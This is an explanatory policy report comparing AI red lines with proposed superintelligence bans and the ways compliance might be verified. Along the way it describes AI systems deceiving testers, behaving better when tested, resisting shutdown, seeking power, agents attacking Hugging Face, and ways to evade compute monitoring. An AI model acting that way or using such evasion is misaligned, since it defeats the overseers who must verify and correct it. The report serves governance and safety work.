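The example on self-replication cites the Chinese and Western scientists, but it is looser than their Beijing line. It would forbid systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", and it does not mention assistance. The managers who signed the form and went home for a month would therefore be within the rules. The example on cyberattacks is also looser, because it prohibits only the "uncontrolled release" of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer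 could build such an agent and lend it to vetted defenders. But this example is much more specific about the attacks it covers, which include attacks on well-defended infrastructure in which AI carries out every stage, and the discovery and use of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

### The Athens workshop

In December 2025 The Future Society, one of the organisers, tried to make such examples more precise at a closed session in London during the Athens Roundtable conference. It gathered 76 experts from 16 countries, drawn from governments, universities, campaign groups and frontier AI companies. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) sets out the red lines they discussed and reports that these had notable support but not full consensus.

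On self-improvement, participants discussed a ban on AI systems that update their own weights in real time, and on "online learning", in which a system keeps learning from new data while people use it. This is more concrete than the Beijing wording, but it targets the wrong activity. The ban would not cover a model that writes the code for its successor, because the model's own weights would not change, yet the report names automated research at AI companies as a possible route to superintelligence. The ban might, however, cover a spam filter that learns from each day's mail. Participants recognised part of the difficulty, noting that developers already use AI to train and improve other AI and that any limit will look arbitrary because the process is continuous.

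The participants had more success with power seeking. They proposed keeping advanced models away from the hardware the models run on, and from large financial and cloud computing services. This is close to the list of special cases the OECD essay suggests, and an auditor could check it without deciding what "unduly" means. But the participants also saw that a capable model might get around the rule by persuading a person to buy or unlock things on its behalf.

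For chemical and biological weapons, the experts discussed technical safeguards to stop models from producing formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that someone could use to make them. Applied strictly, this would block a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Chlorine, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to disinfect swimming pools. Several participants preferred to rely on the existing weapons conventions and ask courts to apply them to AI, because a new treaty might be weaker than the old ones.

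They had the most difficulty with persuasion. One proposal would bar a system from public release if it could shift users' beliefs, or make users emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of them. Nobody could settle what counts as "material" manipulation. It is also hard to prove that a chatbot caused a particular psychological harm, since the effects differ from person to person and may take years to appear. The report recommends experiments that compare what people can do alone, what they can do with AI and what AI can do by itself. Such experiments could measure how many people's minds a system changes, but they could not determine how many would be too many.

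The participants wanted a person to confirm every decision to use lethal force. They doubted that anyone could verify this, because an inspector cannot easily tell an officer who weighs each strike from one who approves whatever the system recommends. They also discussed limits that appear in neither the Beijing list nor the Global Call's examples, such as forbidding AI to decide criminal sentences.

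The organisers of the Global Call say six areas of risk came up "independently" at every one of their workshops, and take this as a sign of convergence. This is fairly weak evidence, because the same campaign had convened or joined these events, and people who attend a workshop on red lines have usually read the existing lists. The London group also disagreed with the Call about method. Most participants thought governments would avoid binding international limits for now, and preferred to write red lines into public purchasing rules, regulations for particular industries and model laws that countries could adapt.

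### Uses and behaviours

The table below sorts the proposals by whether they restrict people or AI systems. For the Global Call's ten examples, it uses the organisers' own division. Some subjects, such as impersonation, could go in either group.

| Kind | What the red line would forbid | IDAIS, Beijing 2024 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, examples | The Future Society, Athens workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
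| Use | Leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use | Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use | Mass surveillance and social scoring | No | Yes | Political surveillance only |
| Use | Passing AI off as a human | No | Yes | No |
| Use | Sexual abuse images of children; hidden or manipulative contact with minors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use | Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | No | Yes | Yes |
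| Use | Letting AI run power, water or financial systems alone | No | No | Yes |
| Use | Letting AI decide criminal sentences | No | No | Yes |
| Behaviour | Copying or improving itself without human permission | Yes, and requires human help | Yes | Real-time self-modification only |
| Behaviour | Seeking power | Yes | No | Through limits on access to money and hardware |
| Behaviour | Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
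| Behaviour | Carrying out serious cyberattacks | Yes | Uncontrolled release only | Listed as a risk, without a matching line |
| Behaviour | Deceiving designers or regulators about dangerous abilities | Yes | No | Hidden communication only |
| Behaviour | Being impossible to shut down after a loss of control | No | Yes | Listed as a risk, without a matching line |
| Behaviour | Encouraging users to harm themselves or others | No | No | Yes |

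All five Beijing lines concern AI behaviour, because the scientists were mainly worried about catastrophes. The later lists add uses that harm people without endangering humanity, which matter a great deal to the human rights groups in the Global Call's coalition. Only weapons of mass destruction appear in all three columns without a qualification.

### Where the lists overlap with a superintelligence ban

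The two approaches come closest on self-improvement. The London experts feared that AI systems improving AI systems could lead to superintelligence faster than anyone could check each step. A red line on self-improvement would close only one route to superintelligence. A company could in principle build a superintelligence without crossing the Beijing line on self-improvement if engineers approved and helped with every step. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), published a year after the Global Call, CeSIA and The Future Society asked for limits on recursive self-improvement in particular.

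The lines on cyberattacks and deception might rule out superintelligence more completely. By definition, a superintelligent system would be better than any human at hacking and lying. If "able" in the Beijing statement refers to what a system has learned to do, any superintelligence would breach both lines, whatever safeguards its developer added. If safeguards count, a developer could build one but would have to prove that the safeguards worked.

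Like half of the superintelligence statement's first condition, the termination principle would forbid a system that people cannot control. No red line corresponds to the second condition, strong public buy-in, so under the red lines a company that had satisfied every regulator could switch on a superintelligence that most of the public did not want.

Most of the red lines on uses of AI have nothing to do with superintelligence. A drone that picks its own targets needs only to recognise people and vehicles. A city can track its residents with face recognition, and a fraudster can clone a grandson's voice for a phone call. The software for both would fail at most of what a ten-year-old can do. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit none of this, so someone whose main worry is the police or the army has little reason to settle for such a ban.

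The lists also leave out mass unemployment. The Global Call warns of it, but none of its ten examples would stop a company from replacing its entire staff with AI. A ban on superintelligence would not protect jobs that ordinary AI could do, but it would prevent the extreme case, in which AI could take almost any office job.

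## Can a ban on superintelligence be written into law?

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States tried to turn the demand for a ban into law. Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on 8 September, and Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. The superintelligence statement could leave its terms open because it binds nobody, but a court would have to know what these bills forbid, since people could go to prison under them.

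### How the American bill defines superintelligence

In the summary they published on 3 September, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. The first covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

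The summary's definition sets a much lower bar than the 2025 statement's. A system that drafts contracts, translates novels and writes software about as well as a competent professional arguably matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it would be a superintelligence under the summary. Under the statement, it would have to beat the best lawyers, translators and programmers by a wide margin and do the same in almost every other field. The summary also doesn't specify which humans a system must match. If an average adult is enough, the definition might already cover the leading chatbots.

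The sponsors seem to have raised the threshold for a ban before they introduced the bill. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the introduced version as covering a system that beats human performance in "most domains or tasks". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also reports that the system must exceed human ability, so one that only equalled people would be legal under this part of the bill.

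Even so, the introduced bill's threshold is well below the statement's. Suppose an examiner listed 100 cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than people at 51 of them would count as a superintelligence under the bill, whereas the statement's preamble describes one that easily outperforms people at nearly all 100. The result would also depend on how the examiner divided up the tasks. If each programming language were a separate task, a good coding model would reach 51 much sooner.

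The second definition avoids this counting problem, but nobody can test it directly, because that would mean letting a system try to disempower humanity. Testers would have to look for lesser abilities that such an attempt would need, such as breaking into military networks, and then judge whether together they would be enough for it to succeed.

### Precursors, the pause and the penalties

The bill deals with this difficulty by also banning systems on the way to superintelligence. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason, identifies two of them: the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying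 the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives it as an example of the dangerous abilities the ban would cover.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. That would cover someone who had downloaded such a model but never run it, as well as an investor who had funded one without ever seeing it. Deployment inside a company also counts, so the ban would cover agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that breach, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

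The pause on other advanced AI would instead depend on training compute. It would apply immediately to systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, a total that a cluster of 10,000 modern chips could reach in less than 12 days. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, set its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>, according to Congress Docket.

Stan explains that the pause would end only when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and had set clear rules. Opponents of the department who underfunded it or blocked the appointment of its leaders would therefore prolong the pause, which they presumably also opposed.

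Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing anything to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

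A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves the company. The criminal penalties also apply to reckless violations, so a developer who trained a large model knowing it might learn to hack could face them even if nobody wanted it to.

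### Whether the bill would outlaw models already in use

Reason objects that the bill would make today's leading models illegal. It cites the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, who said when they introduced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. If the sponsors are right about the models, their developers would be breaking the law as soon as the bill took effect.

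The bill might ban current models even if they only help with research, because it covers models that "greatly" accelerate research as well as those that "automate" it. In early November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. *Reason* accepts that people could argue over whether a doubling is "great", but points out that "greatly" does not apply to "automate". A model that automated a modest part of the work might therefore be illegal even if the research as a whole went no faster.

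The same article also criticizes the bill for banning systems because of what they could do rather than harm they have done. This is a weaker point, because many laws work that way. The police can arrest someone for keeping a homemade bomb before it goes off. But a bomb has few harmless uses, whereas a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also help the bank fix them.

The article also notes that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill, without a definition. The precursor on AI research covers the same ground, so the missing definition matters less than it might. The phrase "could lead to" may be a bigger legal problem. Almost any advance in AI could lead to superintelligence by some route, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The list of six traits limits the problem, but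 only if courts treat the list as complete.

The sponsors have not rejected the broad reading. According to Roll Call, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring. His statement is compatible with outlawing the most capable general-purpose models, because smaller and more specialised ones would remain. Sanders argues that if the companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. In this view, today's models are part of the danger, so it would be strange for the bill to exempt them.

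The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities is also a partial answer. A company might be able to keep a model if it could remove the model's ability to hack. Removing the ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that ability consists largely of programming, statistics and reading scientific papers, which customers pay for. It is also unclear what the department could license. The pause is temporary, but the ban on precursors is not, so a new frontier model would have to lack several abilities that current ones already have.

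A ban can be narrower than this. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping further advances in dangerous capabilities while letting people keep using current, safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is seriously concerned about superintelligence. Sanders and Casar could have similarly exempted systems released before a certain date, though this would have left the models that worried them in use.

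The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Cappelletti gives it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, even though several employees of leading AI companies support it. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". The bill had not passed by early December and will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Casar has since said that a narrower bill on recursive self-improvement alone might attract some Republicans.

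### Sobel's bill in Britain

ControlAI drafted the British bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition does not mention human cognitive ability.

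This resembles the second American definition, but the bar is lower because the system needs to overpower only British institutions, not humanity. It could cover a system with only one exceptional skill. For example, a program that could shut down every police force's communications for a month might well count under the draft, even if it could not write a competent letter and was nowhere near superintelligence in the usual sense. A true superintelligence would almost certainly count too, so the definition probably errs only by covering too much.

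Sobel had earlier proposed a narrower definition in an amendment to other legislation. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The program that silenced the police would probably not meet all three tests. The same MP and campaign group have used two definitions, which suggests that the term's legal meaning is far from settled.

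The draft has three kinds of precursor and treats each differently:

- Resources, which the government would monitor. Computing power is the only one that the draft requires ministers to list. Large suppliers would keep a register of who was using it, how much they had and, where known, what for.
- Skills, which developers would have to take precautions against improving. There are four: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Developers would have to screen their training data and avoid rewarding a model for getting better at any of these.
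- Accelerants, which the draft would ban outright. The only one so far is automated AI research and development.

The skills count only if a system can exercise them "independently". A system still counts as independent if a person only signs forms or carries out its instructions. The draft also exempts free expression, so a chatbot that talked someone into an opinion would not be showing the forbidden skill, however persuasive it was.

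Under the "precautions", anyone who sets out to materially improve one of the four skills commits the main offence of helping to develop a superintelligence. If the improvement is accidental, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of developing one, then considers whether the developer was reckless. Hoping to cure a disease is not a defence.

The maximum sentence for the main offences, and for automated AI research, is life in prison. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, that would be £10 billion, and the court could add nearly £14 million for each day the offence continued. On conviction, the court would also have to order the destruction of the model, its code and its training data, apart from anything needed as evidence. The draft has some errors. For example, the clause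 that sets the fine for neglecting precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

These penalties would apply only to work done in Britain. An American executive who directed a banned project in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would commit an offence, but the executive's company could do the same work in California. Sobel and ControlAI therefore see the bill as a first step, and the draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban that provides for inspecting other countries.

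The bill has support from several parties. The MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham on 11 September came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. They included John McDonnell from the left of the Labour Party, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and Robin Butler, the former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They asked the government to build "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat.

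The UK government considers the bill the wrong approach but did not rule out legislation entirely. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was still open to narrower measures against particular national security risks, which sounds closer to red lines than to a ban.

The bill has little chance of becoming law without the government's support. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP speak briefly in favour of a new law but does not guarantee a full debate. Its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was scheduled for 13 November 2026. Such bills wait behind others scheduled for the same day, and if time runs out, a single MP can stop one by objecting. The bill had not become law by early December, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very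 rarely do. Sobel argues that his bill will still "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

### One research model under five texts

To see how the texts differ, suppose a company has a model that designs experiments and writes the code for training its successor. With its help, the company trains a new model in four months instead of twelve. A researcher approves each step before it begins. The model is worse than most people at many other tasks and is not unusually good at hacking, weapons design or deception.

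The superintelligence statement would not forbid this model, since the model does not outperform people at nearly everything. It would forbid a project that used the model to build a superintelligence, at least until scientists and the public agreed to it. Even this first model might be part of a forbidden project on the broadest reading of "development".

Under the first Beijing red line, the company would comply if its engineers approved each step, ran the training and fixed what went wrong, but not if they only approved each step. On the stricter reading of "able", a model that could do all this work without people would breach the line even if the company never let it do so. If safeguards count, the company could comply by ensuring that the model could not start a training run without a key held only by the engineers.

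The Global Call's example on self-improvement asks only for human authorisation, so the researcher's approval would probably be enough.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the approvals would make no difference, because the first precursor is a capacity that the model has whether or not someone watches it work. The company would struggle to argue that cutting twelve months to four is not a great acceleration. Possession is also an offence, so the company could not even store the model unused.

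The British draft would lead to nearly the opposite result. It bans automated AI research only if the system acts with "material autonomy", meaning that the system shapes the research and nobody has specified or approved the direction before each important stage. The researcher's approvals therefore take the model outside the ban on accelerants, though approvals given even a day late would not. The draft is oddly lenient about the quality of the approval, because its rule against counting "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement applies to hacking and the other skills but not to research. A tired researcher who clicked "yes" 200 times a day might be enough to keep the company within this rule. The company could still commit the main offence if it recklessly ignored a substantial risk that its work would help to create a superintelligence.

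The table gives the results, along with those for a second case in which the company lets the same model work alone.

| Text | A researcher approves each step | The model works without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Allowed, unless the project aims at superintelligence | Allowed, unless the project aims at superintelligence |
| IDAIS red lines | Allowed if people also help and, on a strict reading, the model could not do the work alone | Forbidden |
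| Global Call | Allowed under its example on self-improvement | Forbidden if governments adopt that example |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| ControlAI's draft | Allowed, unless the company is reckless about creating a superintelligence | Forbidden, with a maximum sentence of life |

The statement that gave the campaign for a ban its name is the most permissive of the five when the model works alone. The Beijing red line would give more protection against AI research running out of control. The American bill is the strictest in both cases because its precursor list covers the model, even though the model is not a superintelligence under the bill's first definition.

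### Do precursor lists turn a ban into red lines?

In practice, a ban on superintelligence and a set of red lines would mostly cover the same capabilities. A company deciding whether to train a model would ask whether it could hack, help with weapons, deceive its testers or automate research, because it can test for those things more easily than for whether the model would be better than people at most tasks or could defeat the army. The four it can test for are also among the five subjects of the Beijing red lines. The fifth, power seeking, has no obvious counterpart among the American precursors, but the British draft partly covers it by including the ability to obtain money. The probable sixth American precursor, resisting shutdown, is close to the termination principle in the Global Call.

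The main prohibition would then add little, since any superintelligence would also break the rules on hacking and deception. The system would probably break them long before it became superintelligent, when there might still be time to stop it.

But the lists in the bills have a different justification from ordinary red lines. The Beijing scientists wanted to forbid AI that helps people build biological weapons because those weapons are terrible, while Sanders and Casar would forbid the same ability because it could lead to superintelligence. Their reasoning has no obvious limit, since skill at mathematics or planning could also lead to superintelligence. The British draft's list would be easy to extend, because a minister could add a new skill or accelerant by regulation if both houses of Parliament approved. Both lists cover only signs of superintelligence, so the bills would not restrict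 face recognition or armed drones if the software had none of the listed abilities.

The American list is also stricter than many red lines because it forbids an ability even when people keep it under control. The British draft is closer to the procedure the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice, with monitoring and precautions before an outright ban. Someone who supports red lines but thinks a ban on superintelligence goes too far might therefore accept most of the British draft and still reject the American bill, although both have "superintelligence" in their titles.

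## How could compliance with either be checked?

Bans on superintelligence and red lines cover many of the same abilities, but their supporters would check compliance differently. Supporters of a ban mostly propose controlling what goes into building an AI system, especially the chips. Checking a red line on behaviour requires testing what a finished system can do.

A ban has to stop a system before there is anything to test, but inspectors can count chips in advance. Aguirre (2025) writes in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make.

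### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed plan for checking a ban is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

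The limits apply to training compute. Anyone could train a model with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations without permission. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to show the treaty's technical body all the code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> would be illegal, except for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Companies could keep running their older models but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

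These limits are strict. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill starts at 10<sup>25</sup>. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a margin for better training methods.

The cap works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Countries would therefore have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Each country would submit a register of its chips, with their locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

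The draft combines a cap on operations with a limit on unregistered chips because a large run would take years on only a few chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second (about 40% of an H100's maximum in a common number format), a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. A company with 1,000 chips would finish in 29 days, but someone with 16 would need about five years. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic, which cuts these times to 12 days and two years.

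The table uses the slower speed, the draft's schedule for registering clusters, and the draft's assessment of what satellites and aircraft can find.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Registered by | Visible from above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Day 10 | Sometimes |
| 100 | 9½ months | Day 100 | No |
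| 16 | 5 years | Year 2 | No |

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate all their clusters, but the appendix's estimate for finding the smallest ones is two years (see the last row).

Once the chips are in declared facilities, inspectors have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Chips exchange much more data during training, so connecting them with slow cables could allow ordinary use while making large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

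### Finding hidden chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies produce the special memory these processors need.

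Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but not a cluster of 16, which uses about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Border guards also can't rely on radiation detectors to find chips, as they can with uranium, because chips aren't radioactive, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

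Paper records help more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and had none of a government's legal powers. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. If a government secretly gathered 100,000 of these chips in one place, it could reach the draft's cap in an afternoon.

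A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the order. Each country would face at most 20 a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although nobody has ever demanded one. A veto would at least alert the other side, which could keep watching with its own satellites and spies.

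### What undermines a cap on compute

Better algorithms are the most serious problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In the worked example, 16 chips needed five years to train a model at the cap. After three years of progress at the slower rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. At the faster rate, they could do it in a month after only one year of progress. The treaty's technical body could lower the cap, but it would then have to find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers.

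This is why the draft also limits research. It would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. Researchers could still use AI for drug discovery or climate modelling. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research.

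However, the research itself is easy to hide. Scher reports that about half the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, which is half the size of the largest cluster the draft would leave unregistered. Testing an idea at full scale takes many more chips, so inspectors would be more likely to catch researchers at that stage. Criminal penalties would also discourage people. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would drop to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Tracking people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

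Developers can also spread training over many places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryć, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes training across several data centres from training that relies on contributions from a wider community. Either could let a group use many small clusters, none of which had to register. The draft forbids this, but its original definition of a cluster made the ban hard to enforce. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes the remedy, which is to limit the total memory of unregistered chips as well as their speed. MIRI calculates that this change would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites, with more technicians who might reveal the operation. Cheating would still be possible, and the calculation relies on a simulation of training runs larger than anyone has tried.

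A training cap also doesn't count computation after training, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, these did not seem able to advance AI research very much. METR's more recent estimate of how much AI help has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests that this is no longer true. If so, inspectors would need to know what a running model was working on, which is far more intrusive than checking that it was not being trained. They would also have more places to watch, because a model that needs 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few.

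Inspectors cannot solve this by ordering a company to delete the model, because verifying deletion is an unsolved problem, according to Barnett. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. A country could destroy every copy and still be unable to prove it. The Sanders–Casar bill and the British draft face this problem too, since both provide for destroying illegal systems.

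### Testing for red lines on behaviour

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. To check the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, for example, testers could build a replica of a hospital's network, ask a model to break in and encrypt the records, and count how often it succeeded without help.

One success proves that the model has the ability, but repeated failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. If the model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, 30,000 of a million attempts after its release might succeed. The testers might also have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and a criminal with more patience might do better.

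Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Barnett notes that standard tests often miss important abilities and that researchers struggle to translate results into a level of risk. A regulator might know that a model had solved 60% of a set of hacking problems and still not know whether the model could shut down a power station. This makes it hard to decide what score should count as crossing a red line.

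The right test also depends on whether safeguards count. If they don't, testers need a version of the model without its usual refusals, and if they do, testers need to find out whether a determined user could get past them. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that this was still relatively easy with the leading models, so developers could not rely on passing even if safeguards counted. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use.

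Testers also need a model to test, so if a red line forbids an ability altogether, the developer may already have crossed it by the time anyone finds out. The early-warning thresholds that the IDAIS scientists proposed in Venice would help, provided developers tested often enough during training and abilities did not appear too suddenly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since late 2026, outside evaluators have worked inside two leading developers. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four organisations, including METR. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information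 and ask for publication to be delayed.

An evaluator who works inside a company for months might learn things that a short test would miss, such as how staff use unreleased models or which warnings they ignored. Such long-term access is especially useful for checking red lines on self-improvement and deception, because a company could cross those without releasing anything.

But both companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily. Scher's model for treaty auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A plant's owner cannot dismiss them, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Six people can also review only a fraction of what a large company's AI agents do in a day.

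Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Barnett wants governments to require them, along with reports on models' abilities and on stocks of chips. But a company can report only what it notices, and OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face break-in. A company may also be tempted to describe a serious breach as a minor fault.

Whistleblowers could correct some of these reports and would also help enforce a ban. Scher suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

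### Evidence outside the laboratory

Some red lines are much easier to check because crossing them leaves evidence in public, so an inspector doesn't need to see how the model works. A city that runs a social scoring system has to deny people things, and those people can complain to a newspaper or a court. Mass surveillance requires cameras, contracts and staff. If a company passes its chatbot off as a human, a suspicious customer may be able to expose it.

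Breaches of other red lines leave evidence outside the laboratory only once something has gone badly wrong. The victim of a cyberattack usually finds out eventually, although the traces may not show whether a person or an AI system was responsible. An agent that copied itself onto rented servers would leave bills, and one gathering power might leave a trail of payments and new passwords. But the Beijing red line on cyberattacks forbids even the ability to carry them out, so a developer could be in breach for months before outsiders had anything to find.

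If a model helps someone design a biological weapon, the best evidence is probably in the developer's records of the conversation. The developer has no such records if the user downloaded the model and ran it at home.

Self-improvement and successful deception may leave no evidence visible outside the company. Outsiders might notice that a new model was surprisingly good, but they could not tell whether people or AI systems had done the work, and even insiders find this hard to measure.

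Red lines on use can also be hard to check. Governments could promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but nobody could confirm that they had kept the promise without examining some of their most secret systems, which no nuclear power is likely to show to a rival.

### Which is easier, and how intrusive would it be?

Red lines on visible uses are the easiest to check, since journalists, courts and ordinary regulators can do most of the checking. A compute cap is probably the next easiest to check between rival governments, at least for now. American inspectors could count the chips in a Chinese data centre without trusting a Chinese company's test results, and a site that can train a frontier model in a few weeks is hard to hide. Red lines on a model's capabilities are the hardest to check.

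However, the inspectors could confirm only that nobody had carried out a large training run. This is a reasonable substitute for confirming that nobody is building a superintelligence, but only while such projects need huge numbers of chips. That is why Miotti wants an agreement soon.

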